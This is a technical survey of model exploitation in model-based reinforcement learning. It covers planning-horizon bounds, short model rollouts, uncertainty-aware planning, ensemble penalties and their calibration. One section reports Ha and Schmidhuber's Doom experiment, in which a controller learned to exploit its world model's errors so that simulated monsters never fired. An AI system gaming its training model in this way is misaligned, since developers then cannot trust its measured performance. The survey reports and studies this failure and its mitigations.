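K is the number of controllers that could be optimal at horizon h, given the rewards, under some set of transition probabilities. At h = 1 the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so K is 1 (barring ties) and errors in the predicted next state don't affect its choice. Jiang and colleagues proved that K never falls as the horizon grows and eventually counts almost every controller. With 10 states and 2 actions, K rises from 1 to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible controllers. A long horizon is therefore like an overly flexible curve in statistics, which can fit the noise in a small sample.

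The bound is very loose, so only the direction of the effect is informative. With 10 states, 2 actions, p = 0.05, H = 100 and K at its maximum, the bound is lowest at a planning horizon of about 10 for 10,000 observations of each state-action pair, and about 96 for a million. At 10,000 observations it still allows a loss of 95 out of a possible 100.

Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random tasks with 10 states, 2 actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. For each task they drew 1,000 data sets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 random runs, each 10 steps long, fitted a model to each data set and planned with various discount factors. The best discount factor, on average, rose with the amount of data but stayed between 0.4 and 0.65. This gives an effective horizon of two or three steps, compared with 100 for the true discount factor.

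These tasks probably make short horizons look better than they are in general. Every action leads to one of five states picked at random, so the effect of any choice soon fades, and a planner loses little by ignoring the later effects. The same planner would do badly on a task where one early mistake causes a failure much later.

A second experiment used an exact simulator of a problem called RockSample but planned with a tree search limited to a set number of simulated runs. The limit meant that the search was, in effect, planning with an inaccurate model of the task. An intermediate search depth gave the highest reward at 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 runs alike, and the best depth increased with the number of runs.

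An engineer can also choose the horizon from the data. Jiang and colleagues split the data into three parts, planned a controller in a model fitted to two of them, and scored it in a model fitted to the third, using the task's own discount factor. Planning with the discount factor that had the best average score worked nearly as well as the best fixed choice at every data size. They warned that the scores are biased when the held-out part is small, because a model fitted to a few transitions makes the environment look less random than it is.

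Return also peaks at an intermediate horizon in current planners. *HaM-World* (2026) took world models at a fixed point in training and varied only the horizon of a CEM planner, which was normally 6 steps. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. Compared with 6 steps, planning 20 steps ahead took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long, and the return was higher on only one task and 9% to 86% lower on the other three.

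### Short rollouts from real states

If every training rollout begins at the start of the task, the controller can practise the later part only after a long and unreliable prediction. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, avoided this problem with an algorithm called model-based policy optimization.

1. Fit the model to all the real data so far.
2. Act in the environment with the current controller and store the results.
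3. Pick stored real states at random, run the controller for k steps in the model from each one, and store the predicted transitions.
4. Update the controller on the predicted transitions with a standard model-free algorithm.

On the cart, a five-step rollout that starts at step 150 of a real run lets the controller practise steps 151 to 155 without the model having to predict the first 150. Janner and colleagues note that Sutton's Dyna is the special case where the rollout length k is 1.

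Their theory did not initially support using the model. Let ε_m be the model's average error on the states that the data-collecting controller visits, and ε_π the most that the new controller's action probabilities have moved away from that controller's. For full-length rollouts and rewards of at most 1, they proved that the true return is at least the predicted return minus

2g · (ε_m + 2ε_π) · h² + 4ε_π · h

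With both errors at 0.01 and g = 0.99, this comes to 598, though no return can exceed 100.

Apart from a common factor, adding a model step to a branched rollout of length k removes g^k · ε_π from their bound, because less of the return then depends on the old controller. It also adds ε_m + 2ε_π, because the model can make another error. The added amount is always at least twice the amount removed, so the bound is best at k = 0, where the model isn't used at all.

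Janner and colleagues suspected that the term 2ε_π was too pessimistic because it ignores the model's ability to generalize beyond its data. To test this, they trained a model on one controller's data, continued to optimize the controller, and measured the model's error on each new version. The error rose as the controller changed, but more slowly when the model had more data. If ε′ is the error on the new controller's states, the penalty for an extra step is just ε′, and lengthening a k-step rollout is worthwhile as long as g^k · ε_π exceeds ε′. With g = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.1, the best k is 69 for ε′ = 0.05, 11 for ε′ = 0.09 and 0 for ε′ = 0.1. The formula supports using short rollouts, but the best k is so sensitive to quantities an engineer knows only roughly that it can't be used to set their length.

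In experiments by Janner and colleagues, the algorithm learned from less real data than earlier model-based methods and eventually performed as well as the best model-free methods. It also worked on long tasks where other model-based methods failed completely. The evidence for short rollouts alone is weaker, because the algorithm also used an ensemble of models, and they credit the combination with preventing model exploitation.

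Later work lets the length vary, much as Thrun, Möller and Linden had suggested. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) sets each state's planning horizon according to the largest cumulative model error around that state, using errors learned from experience. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) modifies the algorithm of Janner and colleagues to estimate where the model is reliable and adapt the rollouts to those estimates.

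### A safe horizon

The simulation lemma can also answer the reverse question of how long a horizon a given model error permits. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* answers it for its graded version of exploitation, in which the model and the environment favour opposite controllers, each by more than a tolerance ε. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a worst one-step error δ, no such disagreement is possible if the effective horizon is at most

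[ (1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ] / 2

The result follows from the model's errors on the two controllers. If both preferences exceed ε, these errors add up to more than 2ε, so at least one of them exceeds ε. The lemma bounds each error, and the formula gives the horizon at which this bound equals ε.

With a tolerance of 1, the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√δ. But the maximum return equals the effective horizon, so a tolerance of 1 is 9% of the maximum at a horizon of 11 and 1% at 101. The last column of this table instead applies the same inequality with a tolerance of 10% of the maximum return.

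| Worst one-step error δ | Safe horizon, tolerance 1 | Safe horizon, tolerance 10% of maximum return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 32 | 112 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1,112 |

For a planning horizon 10 times longer, a model must be about 100 times more accurate if the error tolerance is fixed, but only about 10 times more accurate if the tolerance grows in proportion to the horizon.

No better guarantee is possible from δ alone, because the two-state task in which the model swaps a safe and a risky action reaches the limit exactly. In most tasks, model errors do much less harm than the limit allows. The worst state-action pair determines δ, so a pole model that is perfect except for omitting the end of the track has δ = 1. Its safe horizon at a tolerance of 1 is two steps, even for controllers that stay in the middle. The theorem also assumes a finite number of states. In a continuous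 task, a deterministic model that misplaces the pole by a thousandth of a degree would also have δ = 1, since its predicted state never exactly matches the real one.

The paper compares the theorem's bound with the actual disagreement for four pairs of models in a three-state task at g = 0.9, where the maximum return is 10. For one pair with δ = 0.81, the largest disagreement was 0.66 and the bound was 8.8. For another with δ = 0.64, the figures were 4.35 and 8.5. A third pair, with δ = 0.14, ranked the controllers identically, although the bound was 5.6.

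*Dream-MPC* offers a rough comparison with a deep world model. The version that showed little difference between predicted and actual returns on Acrobot Swingup planned 15 steps ahead. For a safe horizon of 15 at a tolerance of 1, the theorem would require an error of at most 0.005 for every state and action, which a model trained on camera images is unlikely to achieve. The gap in returns was small anyway, so it can be much smaller in practice than in the worst case, at least on one task.

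The theorem also doesn't cover the drawback of a short planning horizon. If an engineer cares about the next 100 steps but plans only 11 steps ahead to be safe, the model will rank controllers almost correctly over those 11 steps. But the best controller over 11 steps may still perform poorly over 100.

### What a short horizon leaves unsolved

Shortening the horizon limits how many errors can accumulate, but even a one-step planner can choose the action that the model overrates most. The controller that chose among 100 equally good pushes was planning only one step ahead, and it overrated its choice by 2.5 standard deviations.

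Replanning doesn't necessarily help either. Suppose a robot stands in front of a wall that its model omits, with its goal on the other side. According to the model, the best one-step plan is to move forward. The robot hits the wall, stays where it was, and makes the same plan again. Starting each plan from a real state corrects the robot's position but not the false prediction, so the robot can keep pushing against the wall until someone retrains the model.

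A short plan also omits real consequences. The controller that runs the cart into the end of the track after 40 steps keeps the pole up for the first 30 steps just as well as the one that stays near the middle. With a 30-step horizon, even a perfect model would therefore predict the same return for both. A model that omits the end of the track also predicts both returns correctly over that horizon, but the planner has no basis for choosing the better controller.

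The loss from a short planning horizon depends on the task. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari, 2016) identified features of the rewards and transitions that limit this loss when the model is accurate. In an experiment with images as input, *Dream-MPC* tested an earlier planner that improves a controller's actions with a one-step horizon. That planner scored lower than the controller alone on three of four tasks, including 591 against 751 on Cheetah Run, in which a simulated animal has to run fast. The 15-step planner scored 836 on that task. *Dream-MPC* attributes the earlier planner's lower scores to its one-step horizon, but the two planners also differed in how many plans they tried and how long they improved each one.

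The usual way to give a short plan some foresight is to add a learned value function V, which estimates the return from the last predicted state onward. The planner then maximizes

r̂₁ + g·r̂₂ + … + g^(N−1)·r̂_N + g^N·V(ŝ_N)

where ŝ_N is the predicted state after N steps. Most of the total can come from V. If every reward is 1 and g = 0.99, a four-step plan has a predicted return of 100, of which the four rewards contribute 3.9 and V contributes 96.1. An error of 5% in V would outweigh all four rewards. Even with a 15-step plan, V would supply 86% of the total.

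The value function V is also learned, and because the planner uses it to compare final states, the planner tends to favour states whose value V overestimates. Even with a short horizon, the planner's estimate still covers the whole future, but errors about what happens beyond the horizon now come from V instead of the forward model.

*Dream-MPC* reports such errors in TD-MPC2, a system that plans three steps ahead and adds a learned value. On Dog Run, where a simulated dog with 38 controls has to run, TD-MPC2 overestimated values early in training and underestimated them later. Earlier work had traced the overestimation to training the value function for a controller network on experience generated by the planner's actions. In BMPC, a related system whose controller learns to imitate the planner, episodes with larger value errors had lower returns. The rank correlation was −0.74 when the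 controller acted alone, and −0.66 and −0.59 with two different planners. This doesn't prove that the value errors caused the low returns, since a dog that stumbles also reaches states for which the value function has little data.

In another test on the same task, *Dream-MPC* took value networks from a TD-MPC2 system trained without its planner and applied them to runs by a much stronger controller. The networks gave nearly the same value to every run, far below the returns the controller achieved. Such networks give a planner little guidance towards states better than those in their training data.

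## Does it help if the model knows where it is uncertain?

A certainty-equivalent planner treats its learned model as exactly true, so it gives a guess the same weight as a prediction based on a thousand observations. If the model also estimates how uncertain each prediction is, the planner can avoid actions whose outcomes are unclear.

Dual control, a branch of control theory that dates back at least to the 1970s, divides a control decision into three parts. The deterministic part picks the best action assuming the model is perfect. The cautionary part picks the action with the best expected result given the model's uncertainty. The probing part picks a worse or riskier action now to produce data that will improve later decisions.

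Suppose, for example, that a push u has the outcome b·u and the target is 3. The engineer's estimate of b is 2, with variance v. The expected squared miss is

(2u − 3)² + v·u²

A certainty-equivalent controller ignores the second term and chooses u = 1.5. A cautious controller minimizes the whole expression, which gives u = 6/(4 + v), or 1.2 when v = 1. This smaller push falls short of the target on average, but a larger push would magnify any error in b. Its expected squared miss is 1.8, compared with 2.25 for the larger push.

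If the measured outcome contains noise with a variance of 1, one trial with a push of u reduces the variance of b from 1 to 1/(1 + u²), which is 0.41 for a push of 1.2 and 0.20 for a push of 2. A probing controller might therefore push harder than 1.2 if it still has many similar decisions to make.

Caution without probing can stop learning. If v = 100, the cautious push is only 0.06, and one trial with it reduces the variance from 100 to 75. A push of 1 would have reduced it to about 1. The controller barely moves because b is so uncertain, and such small movements do little to reduce that uncertainty. This is much like the deadlock that Schmidhuber described.

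### A cart that must not drop its pole

Schneider's *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning* (1996) combined caution with a nonlinear learned model. He had factories in mind, where production lines usually run conservatively, so their data cover only a narrow range of operation. Managers would like the lines to respond faster but can't risk failures during learning, so Schneider left out probing.

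Like Atkeson's robot, Schneider's system used locally weighted regression, but in a Bayesian version that starts from a vague prior and returns a probability distribution for the next state. This distribution is very wide where there are few observations. Schneider thought it at least as important for a model to predict high uncertainty in such regions as to interpolate well where it has data.

He planned by dynamic programming, which calculates V(x), the lowest total cost from state x to the end of the task, for every state on a grid. A planner that trusts its model repeats the first of these updates until V settles, and a cautious planner repeats the second:

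V(x) ← min over u of [ L(x, u) + V(f̂(x, u)) ]

V(x) ← min over u of [ L(x, u) + E V(x′) ]

Here L is the cost of one step, f̂ gives the single predicted next state, and E V(x′) is the average of V over the model's distribution of next states. Schneider's planner used the first update only where that distribution was much narrower than the grid spacing.

The task was to move a simulated cart to the origin as quickly as possible without dropping its pole. The cost of each step was the sum of the squares of the four state variables plus 0.01·u². Dropping the pole added a penalty of 1,000,000, and the planner added the same penalty for leaving the grid. An action with a 1% chance of failure therefore added 10,000 to the expected cost.

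Schneider first fitted a linear model to 20 observations of small random pushes and derived a standard linear controller from it. This controller balanced the pole and could bring the cart back from distances up to 10. He then ran the controller from a distance of 1, with random variation in the pushes, to collect 50 observations for the local regression. The table shows the results when the cart started at a distance of 17.

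| Controller | Data points | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Linear controller | 20 | Failure |
| Planner that trusts its model | 50 | Failure |
| Cautious planner, trial 1 | 50 | 12,393 |
| Cautious planner, trial 2 | 221 | 7,114 |
| Cautious planner, trial 3 | 272 | 6,270 |

To speed up a cart without dropping the pole, a controller has to lean the pole in the direction of travel, and a faster move needs a bigger lean. The 50 observations came from gentle movements with the pole near upright. According to Schneider, the planner that ignored model uncertainty crashed because its best path took the pole to angles and angular speeds far from these data. The model had to extrapolate there, and the plan made no allowance for error. The same planner succeeded from a distance of 12, presumably because a shorter trip needs less lean.

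The cautious planner had the same 50 observations, so the comparison isolates the effect of caution fairly well. In its first trial it kept the pole within 0.13 radians (about 7 degrees) of upright and overshot the goal instead of braking hard. The data from each trial made the model more certain about larger angles, so the next plan was less cautious. The cost halved over three trials and then stopped improving significantly. However, Schneider reported only one simulated task, and his planner never took actions in order to learn more about the system. The final controller may have been close to the best possible, or caution may have kept it from trying something better.

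Schneider's calculation also treats the model's error at each step as independent of the error at the step before, which he acknowledged is false. When a smooth model describes a smooth system, nearby states have nearly the same error, so the error at one step is nearly repeated at the next. Repeated errors add up instead of partly cancelling as independent errors do. If the error at each step has a standard deviation of 0.1, the total after 25 steps has a standard deviation of 0.5 when the errors are independent and 2.5 when the same error repeats. If a total above 1 would drop the pole, the chance of failure is 2% in the first case and 34% in the second. A planner that assumes independence can therefore greatly underestimate the risk of a long plan.

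### Averaging over plausible models

Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011) built on Schneider's approach in *PILCO*. They called the underlying problem model bias, the assumption that the learned model resembles the real environment closely enough. Many different functions can fit a small data set, so a method that picks one of them makes essentially arbitrary predictions away from the data, with full confidence.

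PILCO uses a Gaussian process as its forward model, which is a probability distribution over smooth functions that could have produced the data. For each state and action, the model returns a mean and a variance, and the variance grows with distance from the data. To predict a run, PILCO passes a distribution of states through the model at each step and approximates the result by a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. It then uses the gradient of the expected cost to adjust the controller so that this cost falls, runs the new controller once in the environment, adds the data and refits the model.

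PILCO learned to swing up a hanging pendulum on a real cart and balance it from 17.5 seconds of experience in total. By Deisenroth and Rasmussen's count, earlier methods that learned a cart-pole task without expert knowledge had needed at least ten times as much. In simulation, PILCO needed 60 to 90 seconds of experience for a cart with a double pendulum and about 30 seconds for a unicycle.

PILCO also tested how much the uncertainty itself contributed. In a simulated version of the swing-up, the test used only the mean of the Gaussian process and kept everything else the same. Learning failed. The first data contained no states near the target, so the planner had to extrapolate. Far from the data, PILCO's mean prediction is that the state doesn't change, so a pendulum would hang in the air at any angle. With the variance included, the planner treats the outcome there as unknown. This is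 the most direct evidence in the early papers that a model's uncertainty can determine whether learning succeeds, although it comes from a single task.

PILCO doesn't always avoid uncertainty. Its cost function is 1 − exp(−d²/c²), where d is the distance to the target and c sets the function's width, so the cost never exceeds 1. The table shows the expected cost of a single state variable for c = 1.

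| Mean prediction | Standard deviation 0.1 | Standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| On the target | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| 3 units from the target | 1.00 | 0.88 |

Near the target, an uncertain prediction gets a higher average penalty than a certain one, so the controller is cautious. Far from the target, an uncertain prediction gets a lower average penalty, because the state might turn out to be closer to the target than expected. The controller therefore tries uncertain actions while it is doing badly, without a separate term to encourage probing. In Schneider's task, the penalty for failure was so large that averaging over possible outcomes made the controller avoid uncertain actions.

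PILCO makes the same false assumption as Schneider, treating model uncertainty much like noise that is independent from one step to the next. Deisenroth and Rasmussen conceded that this can underestimate the uncertainty, but argued that their normal approximation usually overestimates it. Their simulations suggested that the predictions were usually not overconfident.

### Ensembles of networks

Gaussian processes become hard to use when the state has many variables. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, give this as PILCO's weakness and note that neural networks have since become the dominant approach. An ordinary network gives no estimate of its own uncertainty. A common solution is to train several networks from different starting weights, often on different resamplings of the data, and measure how much they disagree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook,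 defines the disagreement of M networks as

u(s, a) = (1/M) · Σ ‖f̂_m(s, a) − μ(s, a)‖²

where f̂_m is the prediction of network m and μ is the average of all M predictions. If five networks predict pole angles of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 degrees, u is 0.004. If they predict −1, 1, 2, 3 and 4 degrees, u is about 3.

Two 2018 papers established ensembles as a defence against model exploitation. Kurutach and colleagues trained a controller on rollouts in which a randomly chosen network predicted each step, and ended each round of updates when too few of the networks predicted further improvement. Chua and colleagues used a planner, PETS, instead of a trained controller. It simulated each candidate action sequence many times using different networks and chose the sequence with the best average return. In both methods, a controller or planner gains little by exploiting an error that only one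 network makes.

Ensembles protect less well against errors that the networks share. In the earlier example of 100 equally good pushes, the planner overrates the chosen push by 2.5 on average. Averaging the predictions of five networks reduces this to 1.1 if their errors are independent, but only to 2.2 if the errors of different networks have a correlation of 0.75. Networks are likely to share errors caused by gaps in their training data. For example, five networks trained on data from near the middle of a track may all predict that the cart rolls past the end, and the ensemble's estimated uncertainty there would then be low.

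### Penalties when no new data are available

Each of these methods can learn from its mistakes, because the controller eventually runs in the environment. Offline reinforcement learning works from a fixed set of recordings, so a false prediction that the controller exploits is never corrected. In 2020, two methods addressed this by building pessimism into the model before optimizing a controller against it.

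*MOPO* (2020) subtracts a penalty from every predicted reward:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ·u(s, a)

where u is an estimate of the model's error and λ sets the size of the penalty. Let U(π) be the discounted total of u over controller π's predicted run, so that the penalized return is J̃(π) = Ĵ(π) − λU(π). Suppose that λU(π) is at least as large as the gap between predicted and true return for every controller. If π̂ maximizes the penalized return and π′ is any other controller, then

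J(π̂) ≥ J̃(π̂) ≥ J̃(π′) ≥ J(π′) − 2λU(π′)

The first step holds because the penalty is at least as large as the gap, and the second because π̂ has the highest penalized return. In the last step, the prediction for π′ may be too low by up to λU(π′), and the penalty subtracts another λU(π′). The main theorem therefore guarantees that the learned controller does about as well as any controller that stays where the model's uncertainty is small. Like Ross and Bagnell's bound, this guarantee is weak when the comparison is with a controller that needs to visit states the data don't cover.

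MOReL, by Kidambi and colleagues, uses a cutoff instead. If two networks in the ensemble disagree by more than a threshold about a state and action, the modified model ends the run there with a large negative reward. Kidambi and colleagues proved that a controller's return in this pessimistic model is approximately a lower bound on its return in the environment. The predicted return therefore won't exceed the true one by much, however far the optimizer raises it, provided the threshold correctly separates known states and actions from unknown ones.

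Both guarantees require an estimate that bounds the true error. *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that one can only try to put an upper bound on this error, because it depends on the unknown real dynamics. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that, in practice, MOPO replaces the bound with a rule of thumb based on an ensemble. The theorem doesn't apply if the ensemble underestimates the true error.

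### How large a penalty?

The weight λ decides which controller wins. The numbers in this example are invented and describe three controllers for a walking robot.

| Controller | Predicted return | Total uncertainty | Penalized, λ = 0.5 | Penalized, λ = 1 | Penalized, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 20 | 5 | 17.5 | 15 | 10 |
| Walks | 100 | 50 | 75 | 50 | 0 |
| Exploits a model error | 160 | 120 | 100 | 40 | −80 |

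With the smallest weight, the controller that exploits the model still has the highest score, and with the largest weight, the best choice is to stand still.

Li and colleagues found this pattern with ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. They trained a world model with five prediction heads on recordings of an expert controller, then trained new controllers inside it with different values of λ. At 0.5 or below, the controllers earned high rewards in the model but failed on the real dynamics, where the robot had collisions or did not walk. At 2 or above, the robot mostly stood in place. At 1, it learned to walk well.

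Li and colleagues also compared their method with versions without a penalty, on a robot arm, a humanoid and ANYmal D. These versions fell or collided in the walking tasks. On the arm, good coverage in the data reduced the problem. Finally, they trained a controller on about an hour of recordings from the real ANYmal D and ran it on the robot, so a penalty can work outside a simulator.

However, Li and colleagues found the best λ by testing the controllers outside the model. An engineer who has only recordings can't do this without running controllers that may be dangerous. The predicted reward can't replace these tests, since it was high for the controllers that failed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that λ needs careful tuning and may have to change from task to task.

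### Does disagreement track the true error?

With a penalty, the optimizer can also exploit errors in the uncertainty estimate. In the earlier example, 10 of 100 equally good pushes had larger errors (a standard deviation of 2 instead of 0.5), and the planner picked one of those 10 about 95% of the time. Subtracting the correct standard deviation from each prediction lowers this to about 60%, and subtracting twice the standard deviation lowers it to about 16%. But if the estimated standard deviation for just one of the 10 is wrongly 0.5, the planner picks that push about a quarter of the time, even with the double penalty.

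Li and colleagues reported that their ensemble's disagreement closely followed the trend of the model's error, and treated it as a measure of how far to trust the model. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested this on the model they released. Over 100-step rollouts, the disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the true error, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. But it greatly underestimated their size. With a well-scaled estimate and normally distributed errors, 68% of errors would be within one predicted standard deviation. At 100 steps, only 4.6% were.

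Singh found three reasons for this. The estimates were already too small at the first step. The five heads also take their input from the same recurrent network, so the members share 89% of their parameters, and their predictions can't differ over anything the shared part leaves out. The released code also feeds the average prediction back to all five heads at every step, which stops their differences from building up along a rollout. When Singh let each head continue from its own predictions, the share within one standard deviation rose from 4.6% to 33%.

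If the uncertainty estimate is too small by a constant factor, a larger λ in the penalty makes up for it, but no single λ can correct a factor that changes. To reach 68%, Singh had to multiply the released model's estimates by 6.6 at one step, 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368 steps. This may matter less for MOPO because, as Singh acknowledges, its penalty is supposed to cover the new error made at each step, not the accumulated error.

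A separate factor for each horizon brought the share of errors within one standard deviation close to 68%, but at 100 steps only 84% were within two standard deviations, instead of the expected 95%. The errors had heavy tails, and very large errors affect an optimizer most, so a penalty that is right for typical errors may still be too small for the actions the optimizer chooses.

Singh trained no controllers in this test, so it doesn't show how much the bad scaling would hurt a controller. A related study, *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026), did train controllers inside learned models. Singh briefly retrained 18 copies of the released model on data from a hand-built physics simulation. All 18 predicted that simulation better than the original did, one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced controllers that failed. Accuracy on recorded data is therefore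 a poor guide to how a model behaves when a controller is optimized against it. The study covers one robot with one gait, all in simulation.

Disagreement is also least reliable for unfamiliar actions, where it is most needed. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) measured how well the disagreement among five networks ranked their errors in predicting compressed image features. The rank correlation was 0.68 for actions like those of a controller trained on the task, but 0.03, no better than chance, for random actions, which were further from the training data. A planner searching for high predicted returns may well propose unfamiliar actions, although they needn't resemble random ones.

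An obvious fix is to add a term to ensemble disagreement for how far a state is from the training data. Vakalis found that this slightly improved the ranking for the networks used to develop the rule. Applied unchanged to two other kinds of world model, it made the ranking slightly worse, lowering the rank correlation from 0.78 to 0.76 in one case and from 0.42 to 0.39 in the other. Disagreement alone was therefore the better general choice, but with a correlation of only 0.42, an optimizer can still find many states where the ensemble agrees and the model is wrong.

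Rollouts can also return to familiar states when the real system would not. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied models that predict a compressed summary of camera images, on four simulated control tasks. It compared body positions in 50-step rollouts, started from familiar and unfamiliar states, with those the simulator produced under the same actions. From unfamiliar states, the disagreement of a five-member ensemble started high, as it should, but quickly dropped to the level seen from familiar states, while the error in the predicted positions kept growing.

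Berger and colleagues suggest that these models pull a rollout towards regions that are common in the training data, where the ensemble agrees because the states are familiar, even though the real system is in a different state. They based this explanation partly on two-dimensional pictures of the rollouts and call it an observation, not a definitive finding. By contrast, unfamiliar rollouts from a model of body measurements in the same study became unstable and visibly uncertain. Even if the explanation is wrong, the drop in disagreement is enough to undermine a penalty, since a controller would be penalized for the first few uncertain steps and hardly at all for the much larger errors that follow.

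## How does the problem appear in agents trained inside deep world models?

The models that Berger and colleagues tested predict a compressed summary of camera images. In an early experiment with this type of model, Ha and Schmidhuber (*World Models*, 2018) trained a controller entirely inside a neural network that imitated part of the video game Doom. The controller learned to exploit the network's errors, and the case has become a standard example of model exploitation. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells it under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

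The controller has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from the other side of a room. It earns one point for each time step it survives, up to 2,100 steps, or about 60 seconds. The task counts as solved when average survival over 100 attempts in a row exceeds 750 steps.

### A game inside a network

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 attempts by a player that moved at random and trained two networks on them. The vision network compresses each frame of the game into 64 numbers, called z, from which it can roughly redraw the frame. The memory network is the forward model, a recurrent network whose internal state h summarizes what has happened so far. It uses z, h and the player's move to predict the next z and whether the player dies.

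The forward model outputs a weighted mixture of bell curves rather than a single prediction, and the program draws the next z from this mixture at random. A mixture suits events that either happen or don't, such as a monster firing.

The controller is a single layer of weights that turns z and h into a move. It has 1,088 weights, while the vision network has 4.4 million and the memory network 1.7 million. Since z has 64 numbers, about 94% of the controller's weights must apply to h.

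Ha and Schmidhuber could train the controller without the game because each z that the forward model produced became the next input. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many sets of controller weights, favours those with the highest scores and samples new sets near them. The algorithm uses only the total number of steps survived, not the model's derivatives, so the wrong slopes that Brody found can't mislead it. But it can still favour controllers that score higher in the model than they would in the game.

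### Monsters that never fire

In early experiments, the controller found ways to avoid fireballs in the model that don't exist in the real game. During some attempts, it moved in a way that kept the monsters from firing any fireballs. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller moved in a way that made it disappear.

Ha and Schmidhuber give the usual explanation that a controller trained in a model can visit states far from the training data, where the model is wrong. The architecture may also have contributed. A single internal state h represents the player, the monsters and the fireballs together, and every move changes h, so a sidestep could also change the model's prediction about a fireball.

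The controller could also read h, the numbers from which the model computes the next frame, whereas a person playing Doom sees only the screen. Ha and Schmidhuber compared this to giving a player access to the game engine's internal memory. Such a controller can detect that the model is about to produce a fireball before it appears in z, and can learn which move prevents it.

They offered this as an explanation, not as the result of comparing controllers with and without h. Removing h would also deprive the controller of information about how things are moving, which a single frame can't show.

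### What the sampling temperature does

Ha and Schmidhuber made cheating harder by using a temperature setting, τ, to control how randomly the program draws the next z. In the usual scheme, the program raises each mixture weight to the power 1/τ, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and multiplies the width of each bell curve by √τ.

Suppose the model gives a monster a 5% chance of firing in some state. At temperature τ = 1, the program uses that 5%. At τ = 0.5 the chance falls to 0.3%, and at τ = 0.1 to about one in six trillion. At τ = 1.3 it rises to about 9%. A low temperature removes rare events from the simulated game, and a high one makes them more common than they should be.

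Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them in the real game. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the number of steps survived. The real-game scores come from 100 attempts.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game | Difference between the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | 1,864 |
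| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |
| Random moves | not given | 210 ± 108 | |
| Best earlier entry on the public leaderboard | | 820 ± 58 | |

The two lowest temperatures have by far the largest gaps, but they are not the clearest cases of exploitation. Ha and Schmidhuber report that at 0.10 the monsters fail to fire whatever the controller does. Nearly every controller survives to the end, so the optimizer does not select for dodging, and the controller it produces does about as well in the real game as random moves. A model that gave every controller exactly the same return would be extremely exploitable under the definition based on the gap, but not exploitable under the definition based on rankings, because it would not reverse the ranking of any two controllers.

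The result at a temperature of 1.00, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, is more informative. The controller scored 277 steps higher in the model than in the actual environment, a gap several times larger than chance variation over 100 attempts would explain. Part of that gap could still come from ordinary model error rather than exploitation. The table does not report how random moves scored in the model, which would help to separate the two causes.

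Raising the temperature to 1.15 made the model harder than the game, and the controller did better in the real game than in the model. More randomness probably helps by restoring the fireballs and by disrupting any trick that depends on steering the hidden state h through a precise sequence of values. A controller also needs a wider safety margin to survive unpredictable fireballs. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of the work, likewise credits higher temperature with helping to stop the controller from exploiting the model's flaws.

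Too much randomness makes the simulated game so hard that the controller can't learn much. Players sometimes die for no visible reason, however well they play. The controller trained at a temperature of 1.30 played more cautiously and varied far less between attempts, but it survived about a third fewer steps than the one trained at 1.15. Its predicted and real scores were almost equal, so the temperature with the smallest gap did not produce the best controller.

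The temperature is also hard to choose without testing in the real environment, as is the penalty weight λ in offline reinforcement learning. An engineer who looked only at scores in the model would pick 0.10, the worst setting. Ha and Schmidhuber found that 1.15 was better by testing in the real game.

The temperature adds randomness to familiar and unfamiliar states alike, whereas PILCO's variance reflects where the model lacks data. Ha and Schmidhuber thought that methods like PILCO help to some extent but don't fully solve the problem. They also suggested, without testing it, that model exploitation could explain why many earlier researchers had learned models of games but had not used them to replace the games completely.

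### A controller that can ignore its model

Three years before the Doom experiment, *On Learning to Think* (Schmidhuber, 2015) proposed another way to use an imperfect model. Schmidhuber was dissatisfied with his 1990 systems, which planned by simulating the future one step at a time. He wrote that this works well only in nearly deterministic environments, and that even there the controller must simulate many complete futures. In noisy environments, his early models learned to predict the average outcome. If a monster fires left half the time and right half the time, such a model predicts a fireball in the middle, which never occurs.

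In the 2015 design, the model again learns to predict what the controller will sense, and its weights stay fixed while the controller learns. The design adds trainable connections from the controller to the model's internal units and back. The controller can use them to send signals into the model and read what comes out, both before and while it acts. One extra unit can shut off the model's input from the environment, so that the model responds only to the controller. The controller can also learn to set all the added connections to zero and ignore the model.

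Schmidhuber stressed that parts of the model might be useful even if its step-by-step forecasts are poor. In one of his examples, a model is trained on videos of people putting toys into boxes. A robot's controller could use what the model has learned about these movements, even though the robot's arm moves differently from a human one.

This design avoids much of the problem because the controller learns from trials in the environment. The model supplies information but doesn't compute the reward, so a false prediction can't raise the controller's reward and lowers it if the controller acts badly as a result. The drawback is that learning needs real trials. Schmidhuber argued from information theory that the search should still be much faster than without a model, if the model contains enough information about the task. His report includes no experiments.

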